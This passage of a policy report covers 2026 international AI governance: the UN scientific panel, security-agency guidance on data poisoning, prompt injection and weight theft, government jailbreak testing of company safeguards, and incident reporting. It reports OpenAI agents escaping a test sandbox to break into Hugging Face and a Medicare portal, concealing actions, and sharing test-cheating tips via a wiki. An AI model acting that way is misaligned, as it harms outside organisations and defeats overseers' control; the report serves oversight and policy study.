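The panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It cited a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. The United States and China still produced nearly nine in ten notable models in 2025.

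The panel listed possible responses, such as national or regional safety institutes and seconding technical staff to regulators. It also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. It described existing venues, including the network of safety institutes, as thematic, partial and ad hoc. The panel's support for a UN platform deserves some scepticism because it is itself a UN body, but the network of safety institutes has ten members and so leaves out most of the world.

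### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July, five days after the report came out, so delegations had little time to study it. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. On either count, the Dialogue drew far more governments than any other AI group covered in this report.

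The main product was a summary by the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, of what they heard and where they saw views converging. It does not bind the governments that spoke. The summary records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, for the protection of human rights and children, and for closer cooperation. Developing countries wanted to be able to build and govern AI as well as use it.

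*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the meeting as a rare opportunity when avenues for international cooperation are shrinking. That is a fair reason to value the Dialogue, but it left the harder technical work undone. Eleven weeks later, the panel's co-chair was still asking governments for a common definition of an AI incident. The next session is in New York in May 2027, ten months after the one in Geneva, although the panel had suggested a continuous exchange.

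### A brief on the Hugging Face breach

The panel can move faster than the Dialogue. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 September the panel released its first thematic brief, which used the breach to examine loss of control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the press release for the brief, gives two interpretations of the breach. The simpler one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The other, which the panel considered more serious, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they did.

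These interpretations call for different fixes. Better network isolation would help with ordinary carelessness. But making an agent more competent does not help if it is pursuing the wrong goal, and may make it better at achieving it. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief on this point and on how network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response failed together.

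The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This is broader than the definition in the International AI Safety Report, so a temporary failure can count as loss of control under the panel's definition but not under the report's, even though Bengio worked on both. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not consider the uncertainty reassuring.

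The FAQ describes the panel as an "early-warning system". The brief appeared about two months after a company's disclosure. That is quick for an international body, but it makes the brief an analysis rather than an early warning, and the panel has no power to make companies report to it sooner.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Two days after the brief appeared, the Security Council discussed AI and international security. France, which held the council's presidency, convened the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Bengio and three company heads briefed the 15 members. Government speakers included the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong.

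All four briefers wanted better information about AI incidents, but Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) shows that they asked for different things.

| Briefer | Request |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN panel | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Fast, accurate reporting and classification of incidents, and secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities and threats |
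| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A notification system for incidents that matter to global security |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger global standards for disclosure, possibly with mandatory sharing of agents' full traces (records of what they did) |

These requests would need different members and rules. A channel for unrepaired vulnerabilities has to be small and secret. A notification system has to reach any country that an incident might affect. Full traces would let outside researchers study an incident in detail, but could also expose private data or show others how to repeat an attack. Most of this would first require Bengio's common definition, and participants in OpenAI's 2023 workshop on confidence-building measures had already failed to agree on one.

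Amodei also proposed common tests for dangerous models and an agreement not to use AI to develop biological weapons. Bengio went further and called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

The meeting did not lead to an international agreement, according to RMF24's Polish report *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Miliband said Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House the next day, but in bilateral talks with their own agenda.

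The panel's chair presented its concerns to the Security Council within two days of the brief, and the council made no decision on them. The panel has reached the third of the five levels of result, a joint product. It is unknown whether any government has changed a decision because of the panel's work.

### The American objection and the case for universal membership

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Kratsios made the argument more carefully to the Security Council, saying, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand" (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). He wanted international bodies to share good practice so that each government could build its own expertise.

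The panel's findings strengthen this argument. If most governments cannot assess a frontier model, a global regulator in which each had an equal vote would give much of the power to countries that have to rely on others for the facts. The panel also found little evidence on whether existing governance instruments work, which is a reason to let countries try different rules before they commit to a global one. The American delegate also said in February that these technologies will determine economic and strategic competition, and a government that believes this will not want its rivals to vote on what its companies may build.

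The panel has no regulatory powers, but the United States has some reason to suspect that assessment will lead to regulation. Guterres used the launch of the July report to urge governments to adopt shared rules without delay. Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, called for licensing although the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, even if he was giving his own opinion.

Supporters of universal membership point out that harm from AI does not stay in the countries that build it. The panel warned in September that a local failure could spread across borders, and nobody knows in advance which countries the next one will reach. A small group of advanced countries can also overlook dangers that are obvious elsewhere, such as mobile-money fraud in an East African language. Governments left out would have to rely on foreign companies for information about the systems their countries use. Uruguay,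 speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, asked that they be fairly included in decisions about how the world governs AI.

The American objection is persuasive against a global regulator but much less so against the panel. Kratsios wants governments to understand the technology, and a free report by 40 experts helps with that. Universal membership works well for published evidence, because sharing a report with one more reader takes almost no extra effort. It would be a poor way to share details of unrepaired flaws, which 193 governments could hardly keep secret.

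### The dispute over conflicts of interest

On 25 September the British outlet Byline Times published an investigation of the panel. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel assesses. According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. This admission is important because the panel has "independent" in its name, but it does not prove that anyone altered a finding.

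Panel members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, and they promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN supplies the secretariat but does not review or approve the findings, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

Funding is a weaker point for the panel. The July report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for contributions in cash or in kind, without giving amounts. Tech Policy Press, which covers technology and democracy, had already objected that naming donors does not manage their influence. It compared the panel with the UN's climate panel, where the most serious problem is that governments approve the summary line by line. The AI panel's report does not make clear whether states filter its work in a similar way, or how the panel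 manages its members' interests.

The September brief was critical of OpenAI, which is evidence against a simple bias in favour of the companies, but donors could still influence which risks a panel studies. Outsiders could judge this much better if the panel published the size of each donation, each member's declared interests and when members recused themselves.

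## Joint guidance by security agencies on attacks against AI systems

The UN panel writes for governments, while national cybersecurity agencies write for the companies, hospitals and ministries that build or run AI systems, explaining how to protect those systems from attackers. Since 2023, agencies from several countries have been writing some of this advice together and publishing it for anyone to use.

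### From 18 countries to five

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre led the drafting of the first joint guidelines in November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed them, including Chile, Israel, Nigeria and South Korea. New Zealand's agency, NCSC-NZ, called them the first of their kind to be agreed globally in its announcement, *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), although China was not among the 18.

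Since then, the main documents have come from a much smaller group, the Five Eyes, a long-standing intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| Date | Document | Countries | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for secure AI system development* | 18 | Building AI systems |
| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | 5 | Running systems that someone else built |
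| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | 4 (all but Canada) | Data for training and operating AI |
| May 2026 | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | 5 | AI agents |
| June 2026 | Statement by the agencies' heads | 5 | Preparing for faster cyberattacks |

A smaller group of agencies that already work together every day can probably agree on a draft faster than 23 agencies can. A need for secrecy does not explain the group's size, because all of these texts are public.

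The 2023 guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. The agencies put most of the responsibility on the provider, because customers usually can't see enough of a product to judge its risks (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2023). The guidelines don't cover tests of safety or fairness. The 2024 document is for customers, and the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2024) aimed it at defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. It advises them to ask the developer for a threat model, which describes how someone might attack the system.

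### Poisoned data, hidden instructions and stolen weights

A model learns from its training data, so anyone who can change the data can change the model's behaviour. Security researchers call this data poisoning. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) warns that many large datasets are only lists of links, and that the material behind a link can change after the compilers have checked it. With about $1,000, and in some cases $60, an attacker could gain control of enough material to do damage.

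The main defence is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that can be used to check whether the file has changed. The compilers publish a hash for each item, and users recompute it when they download the item and discard anything that doesn't match. This works only if the compilers had a clean original. Text gathered straight from the open web has no such original, so the agencies suggest trusting an item only when it appears on many different sites. They advise organisations that can't check web data properly not to use it, and they call filtering bad data at this scale a "best-effort endeavor".

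The agencies also say that, as a rule of thumb, a slow decline in accuracy probably comes from ordinary change in the data, while a sudden one suggests tampering. An attacker could presumably avoid detection by making changes slowly.

Hidden instructions like those in the Network's July 2025 tests are usually called prompt injection. They work because models have difficulty separating the text they are working on from the instructions they should follow. The agencies recommend filters for such instructions but expect them to work only partially, so they also advise limiting what an AI assistant can do. For example, an assistant that cannot install software will do less harm when a fraudulent email contains an instruction to download some.

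The third kind of attack is theft of the model's weights. The thief can then run the model without the developer's monitoring. According to the 2023 guidelines, an attacker may also be able to reconstruct much of a model by sending it many queries, so developers should watch for suspicious patterns of use as well as guard the files. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends encrypting the weights, keeping the keys in separate secure hardware, and requiring sign-in methods that a fake login page can't defeat.

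### The 2026 guidance on agents

AI agents made the guidance harder to write, because an agent can do damage even if nobody is attacking it. Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies wrote together, sorts the risks into five groups:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its job requires.
- **Design and configuration:** for instance, the system checks permissions at start-up and never again.
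- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted.
- **Structure:** one agent's error spreads to others that trust its output.
- **Accountability:** nobody can reconstruct which component caused a bad result.

One of the agencies' examples is an agent that installs security updates. An employee asks it to install one and to "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, as the employee wanted, because it has permission to change them and doesn't check whether the employee is allowed to ask for this.

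The behaviour group covers alignment failures. An agent told to maximise a server's running time might switch off security updates, because updates require restarts. Like the earlier International AI Safety Report, the agencies also warn of deception and of agents behaving differently during tests. These risks would not have fitted easily into the 2023 guidelines, which treated safety testing as a separate matter.

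The guidance mostly applies established security practice to AI agents. Each agent should have its own identity and only the access its task needs, and should not be able to alter its own logs. People should approve actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Organisations should start with small, low-risk tasks.

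The agencies acknowledge that existing catalogues of attacks deal mainly with language models and may therefore miss attacks that work only on agents. They also say that methods for testing agents are so immature that reliable validation is "nearly impossible". They ask developers, governments and researchers to share what they know about threats to help fill these gaps.

### How outside knowledge gets in

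The 2023 guidelines name outside contributors, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, the RAND research institute and two Stanford centres. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* also names Amazon, which is missing from the Australian copy of the guidelines. The agencies consulted widely, but neither source describes what each organisation contributed, so it is unclear whose advice the agencies took.

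The 2026 guidance names no outside contributors, though it draws on public catalogues of AI attacks and on accident-analysis methods from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 2025 document bases its warnings about cheap data poisoning on a 2023 paper it cites, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. The paper had been public for about two years when the agencies issued that joint advice.

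Governments get newer knowledge by testing AI systems directly. CAISI and UK AISI have voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 12 September 2025 both companies described the institutes' findings. Only two governments took part, so this work doesn't meet this report's definition of a group of officials and researchers, but its effects are the best documented in this section.

### What the companies fixed

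In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the testers found two new security flaws. Under some conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. Its testers then combined them with a hijacking attack on the AI model, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the early mistake to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's post attributes it to CAISI. Specialists in only ordinary software security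 or only AI might have dismissed the flaws.

From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against the use of its models for biological weapons. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its internal monitoring models. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by fixing product settings, changing how it enforced its rules, and retraining some of the filters that detect dangerous content.

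By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak was still possible, but it took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded. The testers had advantages that real attackers would lack, and without them some of the weaknesses would have been much harder to find.

Both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several successful attacks, including false notes that misled the filters and harmful requests that were disguised or broken up. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of disguised requests. It restructured its safeguards after one universal jailbreak, because patching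 that attack alone would not have stopped similar ones.

These accounts come from companies with an interest in looking careful and cooperative. But they are much more specific than the Frontier Model Forum's claim of unnamed security improvements, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* endorses them in outline. Anthropic's redesign counts as a changed decision, the fifth level of result, because the company links it to the institutes' finding and explains what it would otherwise have done.

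The institutes still work together, and in 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. UK AISI said the model trailed leading American models. Testing also carries risks. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of its hacking tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. UK AISI had switched off some safeguards and given the agents unrestricted internet access to measure their full abilities. It reported no real-world harm.

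### What the Five Eyes tell each other

The five countries' security and interior ministers meet as the Five Country Ministerial. In their 2024 communiqué, they said they were sharing information on how each government was managing the risks of AI. Five Country Ministerial (2026), issued after a meeting in Sydney in August, gives more detail. The ministers discussed which characteristics of an AI model might call for extra government scrutiny and shared lessons from national exercises that rehearsed AI emergencies.

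The communiqué contains neither the characteristics nor the lessons. It is still reasonable evidence for the second level of result, an exchange of information, because the participants name what they exchanged. Companies would like to know which characteristics attract scrutiny, but the ministers may not have agreed on any, or may not want developers to design around them.

The June 2026 statement by the heads of the six cyber agencies probably has the widest gap between what the agencies know privately and what they published. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's version, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, warns that frontier models will transform both attack and defence within "months". It advises exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing updates faster, replacing obsolete software, restricting access and rehearsing for a breach. The advice is good,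 and the agencies admit it isn't new. They published no evidence for their timetable, so readers had to take the urgency on trust.

NDTV reported that the statement named no company or model and came shortly after the US government moved to restrict foreign nationals' access to two advanced Anthropic systems. If the restriction made no exception for allies, it also applied to citizens of the other four countries. Two months later, the five ministers promised to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models".

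Companies can publish more about their tests by waiting until they have fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI described the flaws in its agent after fixing them, when the description was of little use to an attacker. Ministers can't fix a general capability for hacking, so they can't make their evidence harmless in the same way before publishing it.

### The AI Partnership for Defense

Defence ministries have their own forum, the AI Partnership for Defense, which the Pentagon started in 2020. *US, Int'l Military Participants Discuss Multinational AI Cooperation at JAIC-Hosted Meeting* (Rivers, 2020) reported its first meeting that November. According to Defence Online, membership later grew from 13 countries to 16, and Britain became the first country other than the United States to host a meeting.

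The members are defence institutions, which send senior officials and technical experts. They focus mainly on how armed forces can adopt AI, so attacks on AI systems are at most a side issue. They discussed data quality in June 2023, at a meeting that Norway co-hosted, and how to buy AI systems in April 2024. After three years of meeting online, they met in person for panels and table-top exercises on responsible AI, according to the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO).

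The group held its eleventh meeting on 25 June 2025 and covered practical uses of AI, according to CDAO (2025). It had met four times in the two years since its seventh meeting, about once every six months. At that rate, it would have met two or three more times by December 2026, but it is unclear whether it has.

CDAO's announcements list topics and speakers but mention no joint report, standard or test. The Partnership has therefore clearly reached the first level of result. Its host's statements that members shared successes and difficulties are weak evidence that it reached the second. Members may also be keeping some products of their military work private.

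### Does anyone follow the guidance?

The agencies' guidance is a joint product, the third level of result. There is much less evidence that anyone has used it. The agencies' 2025 document on data extends their 2024 document, but this shows little about whether anyone else uses the guidance.

Two firms predicted in 2026 that organisations would adopt the guidance on agents. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), told clients to expect growing pressure to comply and to keep records of how they reduce risks. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* presented the firm's own security framework alongside its prediction. Both firms sell advice on such matters, and their predictions do not show how many organisations changed their practice.

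The agencies observe in the guidance that agents increasingly "support mission-critical capabilities" in defence and critical infrastructure, but they recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Some organisations were evidently already using agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks before the agencies published this advice, and it is unknown how many have since restricted that use.

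In a much lower-stakes incident in Australia that August, an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the Australian Cyber Security Centre pointed to its guidance, in which the agencies had warned three months earlier about agents that reach a goal in ways their user never approved. The assistant still had enough access to do this.

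## The 2026 breaches by AI agents: who was told, when and how

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents got into the systems of two outside organisations. In June, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. In July, agents taking a hacking test escaped OpenAI's isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The UN panel later analysed the July breach. Companies and governments have since published enough dates to show who knew about each breach and when, so the two cases are a good test of whether warnings about AI reach other countries.

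### Hugging Face: a public warning within days

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. Twelve days later, the agents were inside Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the platform's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

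Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and told the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, which had reached some internal datasets and credentials. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models, including one it had not released, were responsible. It said it was publishing preliminary findings to help defenders.

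The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, responded quickly to the news, publishing a notice about the breach on 24 July. The notice closely follows OpenAI's public account, so it is not evidence of a private warning. The agency stressed that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for the test. At the time, nobody in the Australian government knew that another OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards had broken into one of the government's systems five weeks earlier.

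The details came more slowly. Fortune (2026) described a 23-page report from Hugging Face at the end of July, and OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. Axios notes that OpenAI's agents had also got into the environment of a customer of the computing company Modal Labs and into an account at another service. It is unclear when OpenAI told those two victims.

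Public disclosure of one company's failure led at least one competitor to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had searched its past hacking tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident* reports that Anthropic began the search after learning of the Hugging Face case, and that it encouraged other companies to do the same. This change in a competitor's behaviour is the fifth level of result, and it did not require an international group.

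Outsiders had more trouble checking OpenAI's account. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company brought in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, but set the terms of their review. The researchers had a few days in OpenAI's offices and could examine roughly the week of the breach. Their review did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after that week.

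### The Medicare portal: 83 days and a public inbox

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November. The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States, which probably explains why some reports give the earlier date. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a search of billions of past agent runs. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September.

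The email therefore reached the government 83 days after the breach. OpenAI may have been unaware of the breach for the first 54 days, but it knew for at least the last 29. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach then.

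OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email described a "security vulnerability", said an OpenAI model had used it, and offered a briefing. The agency has a security centre that operates 24 hours a day, but staff checked this inbox only once a day and took almost 36 hours to see the message. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that Services Australia reported the incident to the national cyber security centre that day.

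The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập dữ liệu*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, cites the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, as saying that officials understood everything the agent had done only after a later technical meeting with OpenAI, on 22 September.

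Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public the next day in New York, where Altman was asking the Security Council for faster incident reporting. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese complaining about the delay and promising to investigate why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. It later admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

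| Date in 2026 | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent breaks in; neither OpenAI nor the government notices | |
| 27 June | | Monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, which lets the test continue |
| 9–13 July | | Agents break in |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face tells the public |
| 21 July | | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 24 July | | Australia's cyber agency publishes a notice |
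| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach by this date | |
| 26 August | | OpenAI publishes a longer account |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | |
| 11 September | Services Australia sees the email | |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber centre | |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | |
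| 22 September | OpenAI briefs officials on what the agent did | |
| 23 September | Albanese tells the public | |

### Did an international group carry a warning?

The published accounts of the two breaches do not mention a warning from the Network or any other international group. One of these groups may have given a private warning about Hugging Face, but after 21 July it would have added little to what was already public.

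The evidence on the Medicare breach is stronger. Australia's AI Safety Institute is the obvious recipient for a message from its counterparts in the Network, but it heard about the breach from within its own government, four days after the national cyber centre did. The Five Eyes ministers had met in Sydney in August and compared lessons from AI emergency exercises, weeks before the Australian government learned of the breach.

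There is no sign that any member of the Network knew about the breach before Services Australia did, so the Network may have had nothing to pass on. The American and British institutes test OpenAI's models, but it is not known whether the company told either of them about the breach. The Network works on measurement methods, and its published documents do not set up a way to notify members of incidents. The bilateral US–China incident channel would not have helped either, because Australia is not a party to it.

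### The channels that existed

Companies and governments had built several channels for information about AI incidents by then, for different purposes.

| Channel | Who reports | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Other members | None made public |
| OECD common reporting framework | Anyone who adopts it | Depends on the adopter | None |
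| California's Senate Bill 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |

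The Frontier Model Forum agreement of March 2025 is the only one of these designed for companies to exchange information continuously. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Hugging Face was not a member. The agreement covers a break-in by a model only loosely, as evidence of a dangerous capability, and the Forum states that it has no role in mandatory incident reporting. The agreement might have helped Anthropic learn about the Hugging Face breach, but Anthropic could have learned about it from OpenAI's public statement alone.

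Felstead adds that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action can keep competitors from talking to each other. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to specify which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows.

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published its framework for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 criteria for describing an incident are meant to let authorities in different countries compare and combine their records, which should make patterns across many cases easier to spot. But the framework is a reporting format and does not require anyone to alert others, so the Australian government would not have heard the news any sooner because of it.

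### Why the American laws did not help

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover OpenAI's recent incidents. New York's law was not yet in force, and California's defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if it does so outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent reading files about medical spending would not meet most of these conditions.

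The EU's rules led to at least one report, but it concerned a third case. For about two months, OpenAI agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported the case before journalists found it.

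Two members of the US Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. A legal duty may have been more effective than their letter, but this is unproven because the Commission has not disclosed the date. OpenAI defended itself by saying that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, and in September it published its own framework.

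### What a deadline would have changed

If a law with California's 15-day limit had covered the Medicare breach, and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before the company sent its email. Under New York's 72-hour limit, it would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before the email. Neither limit would have shortened the first 54 days, because both run from discovery. For faster discovery, developers would have to monitor their agents' work more closely, and the owners of the systems would have to notice intruders.

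Even a faster report would have gone to the wrong place, because these laws direct reports to authorities in California, New York or the EU. An Australian agency would have heard only if one of those authorities had passed the report on. The EU's AI Office belongs to the Network, so it at least has counterparts to contact. The simplest rule for breaches of a foreign government's systems would be a duty to tell that government directly, through a contact point it has named and staffs day and night.

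Australia is moving towards mandatory reporting. Its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. HeadTopics reports that these include mandatory reporting within a set time, not yet decided, and some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. It also reports that national standards due by the end of 2026 would specify how companies must notify the government. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises the Guardian, describes a weaker commitment, to "consider" mandatory reporting.

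Protecting companies that report promptly partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's worry that they hold back when candour can get them into trouble. The Forum also warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The Medicare case supports both setting deadlines and allowing time for analysis, because OpenAI took at least 29 days to send a first message and officials still needed a technical briefing afterwards. A short notice within a day or two, followed by a full report, would probably have served Australia better than either a quick report or a thorough one alone.

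### The cost of telling more people before a fix is ready

Telling more people about a flaw before it is fixed raises the risk of a leak. OpenAI's email described a working route into a live government server. Sending the same text to all ten members of the Network would have created many more opportunities for a leak while Services Australia was still checking whether the flaw was real.

Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that AI has cut the time between someone detecting a vulnerability and someone exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Services Australia took about four days to confirm the flaw after seeing the email. By Burke's figure, if the flaw had leaked on the first day, attackers would have had ample time to exploit it before the agency confirmed it. The documents in parliament show that government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce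 the breach before they were ready.

One answer is to separate the warning from the technical details. The system's owner needs to know exactly how the intruder got in, but other governments mainly need to know that a particular company's agent has broken into a public system, so they can search their own logs. Hugging Face did something similar in July, publishing a short public notice in the week it detected the intrusion and a long technical report about two weeks later.

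### What security specialists would pay for

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what would most improve AI security. The team held structured interviews, then refined the results at a workshop. Participants ranked areas of work by importance and, separately, by cost-effectiveness, meaning the security gained for the effort and money spent.

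Survey participants ranked "information and incident sharing" second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The category covers trusted systems through which AI companies, other industries and governments would exchange threat intelligence, incident reports and lessons. The survey came out in July 2026, so the participants probably didn't know about the Hugging Face breach when they made these rankings, and almost certainly didn't know about the Medicare one.

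The rankings are the opinions of a small group and do not measure how well information sharing works. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security tests, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses this and says that some recommendations could expand Irregular's market. RAND, where other authors work, had independent reviewers check for bias. The paper does not list information sharing among the recommendations that match Irregular's services, so this conflict of interest matters less for its ranking than for the ranking of security testing.

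Incident response plans and playbooks ranked third in cost-effectiveness, three places above sharing, but did not make the top ten for importance. The Medicare case gives some support to ranking them above sharing in cost-effectiveness. A plan listing whom Services Australia's staff should call about a reported AI break-in would have cost very little, and might have saved most of the nine days it took for the news to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

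## Unofficial dialogues that bring officials and researchers together

The Forum for Cooperation on AI is an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs with partners. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face, participants discussed the breach. They did not need an agreed government position to raise it.

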